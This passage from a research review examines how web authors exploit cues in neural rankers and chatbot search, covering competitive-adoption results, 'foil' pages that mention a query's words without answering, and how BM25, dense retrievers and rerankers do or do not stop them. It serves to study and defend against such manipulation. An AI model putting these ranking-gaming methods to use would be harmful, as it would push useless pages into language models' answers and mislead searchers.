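Gao and colleagues used a separate model to check whether rewriting had corrupted the documents, and it found invented facts in 3.4% of 3,472 rewrites. Three people also graded 60 documents, and their grades agreed moderately well with Claude's (rank correlation 0.58). But the simulation follows the whole population of documents, so it can't show how much rank an individual author gained by adapting.

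Page authors gain less from exploiting these cues as others do the same. *C-SEO Bench* (2025), a test of methods for making pages more prominent in chatbots' answers, found that early adopters gained substantially, but the gain fell steadily as more publishers adopted the same method and approached zero when all of them had. A ranking has a fixed number of places, so one page can rise only if another falls. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a critical survey, concludes that tests with a single optimising author can't predict what happens once many optimise. It recommends repeating each test with, for example, 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the documents altered.

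By this standard, the foil experiment measures the advantage of being first. Readers can still be worse off after that advantage disappears, because if every page adds the same useless sentence, the ranking stays the same but every page is worse.

### What a full search system would stop

Defenders of neural search can reply that no serious system relies on a single dense retriever. If a system combines BM25, dense retrieval and a reranker, a page that exploits one of them still has to score well on the others.

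This defence is weaker in the first stage than it sounds, because a system that merges the results of BM25 and a dense retriever can shortlist a page that does well with only one of them. The foil would probably do well with both. For the words in the game's name, BM25 would give a foil with three mentions and half the average length 0.80 of each word's weight, compared with 0.45 for a page of average length with one mention. A match on "publisher" could narrow that gap but probably not close it. BM25's saturation limits the benefit of repeating the name thirty times, but the foil gets its advantage from only three mentions.

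Most of the protection therefore has to come from the reranker. A cross-encoder should detect a missing answer more often than a dense retriever does. But Hagström and colleagues found that rerankers also favour overlapping words to some extent, so the two stages don't fail independently. If a dense retriever let through 95% of foils and a reranker independently promoted 20% of those, 19% would succeed. If every foil the reranker would promote also got past the retriever, the share could reach 20%, and the retriever would have added no protection. No published test seems to have run the Re-DocRED pairs through a complete system, so the real figure is unknown.

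The length of the short list gives better protection. One foil takes only one place in a list of 100, so the page with the answer will usually still be there for the reranker to find. To push it out, an author would need dozens of pages that all outscore it. A system that sends only the top few results of a dense retriever straight to a language model has neither safeguard. The experiment with GPT-4o is the closest to this setup.

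Laboratory documents are also unlike live web pages. The foils are a few lines long, competition entries have at most about 150 words, and the questions in Re-DocRED come from templates. A live search engine can also use links, the site's history and spam filters, which none of these experiments include. But some differences favour page authors. A student competitor has ten rounds and can earn only a small bonus on a course grade, while a company can revise thousands of pages for years with revenue at stake.

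### Evidence from live search

None of the studies described here measured whether page authors exploit these cues in a live search engine. Authors tried to exploit older engines. *RLRF* cites research on keyword stuffing, which targeted word-counting formulas, and on the manipulation of link-based rankings. This shows that authors respond to incentives, but not that they have found the cues specific to neural rankers.

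Mordo and colleagues explain in *CSP* why better evidence is scarce. Web pages change for many reasons, most of which outsiders can't see, so researchers' records of these changes over time can't separate edits made to rank higher from edits made for readers. Outsiders also can't see which ranker produced a given result, or when the company last changed its ranker. A search company could settle much of this by comparing how the same edited pages rank under its old and new rankers, since it has both the pages' histories and the models.
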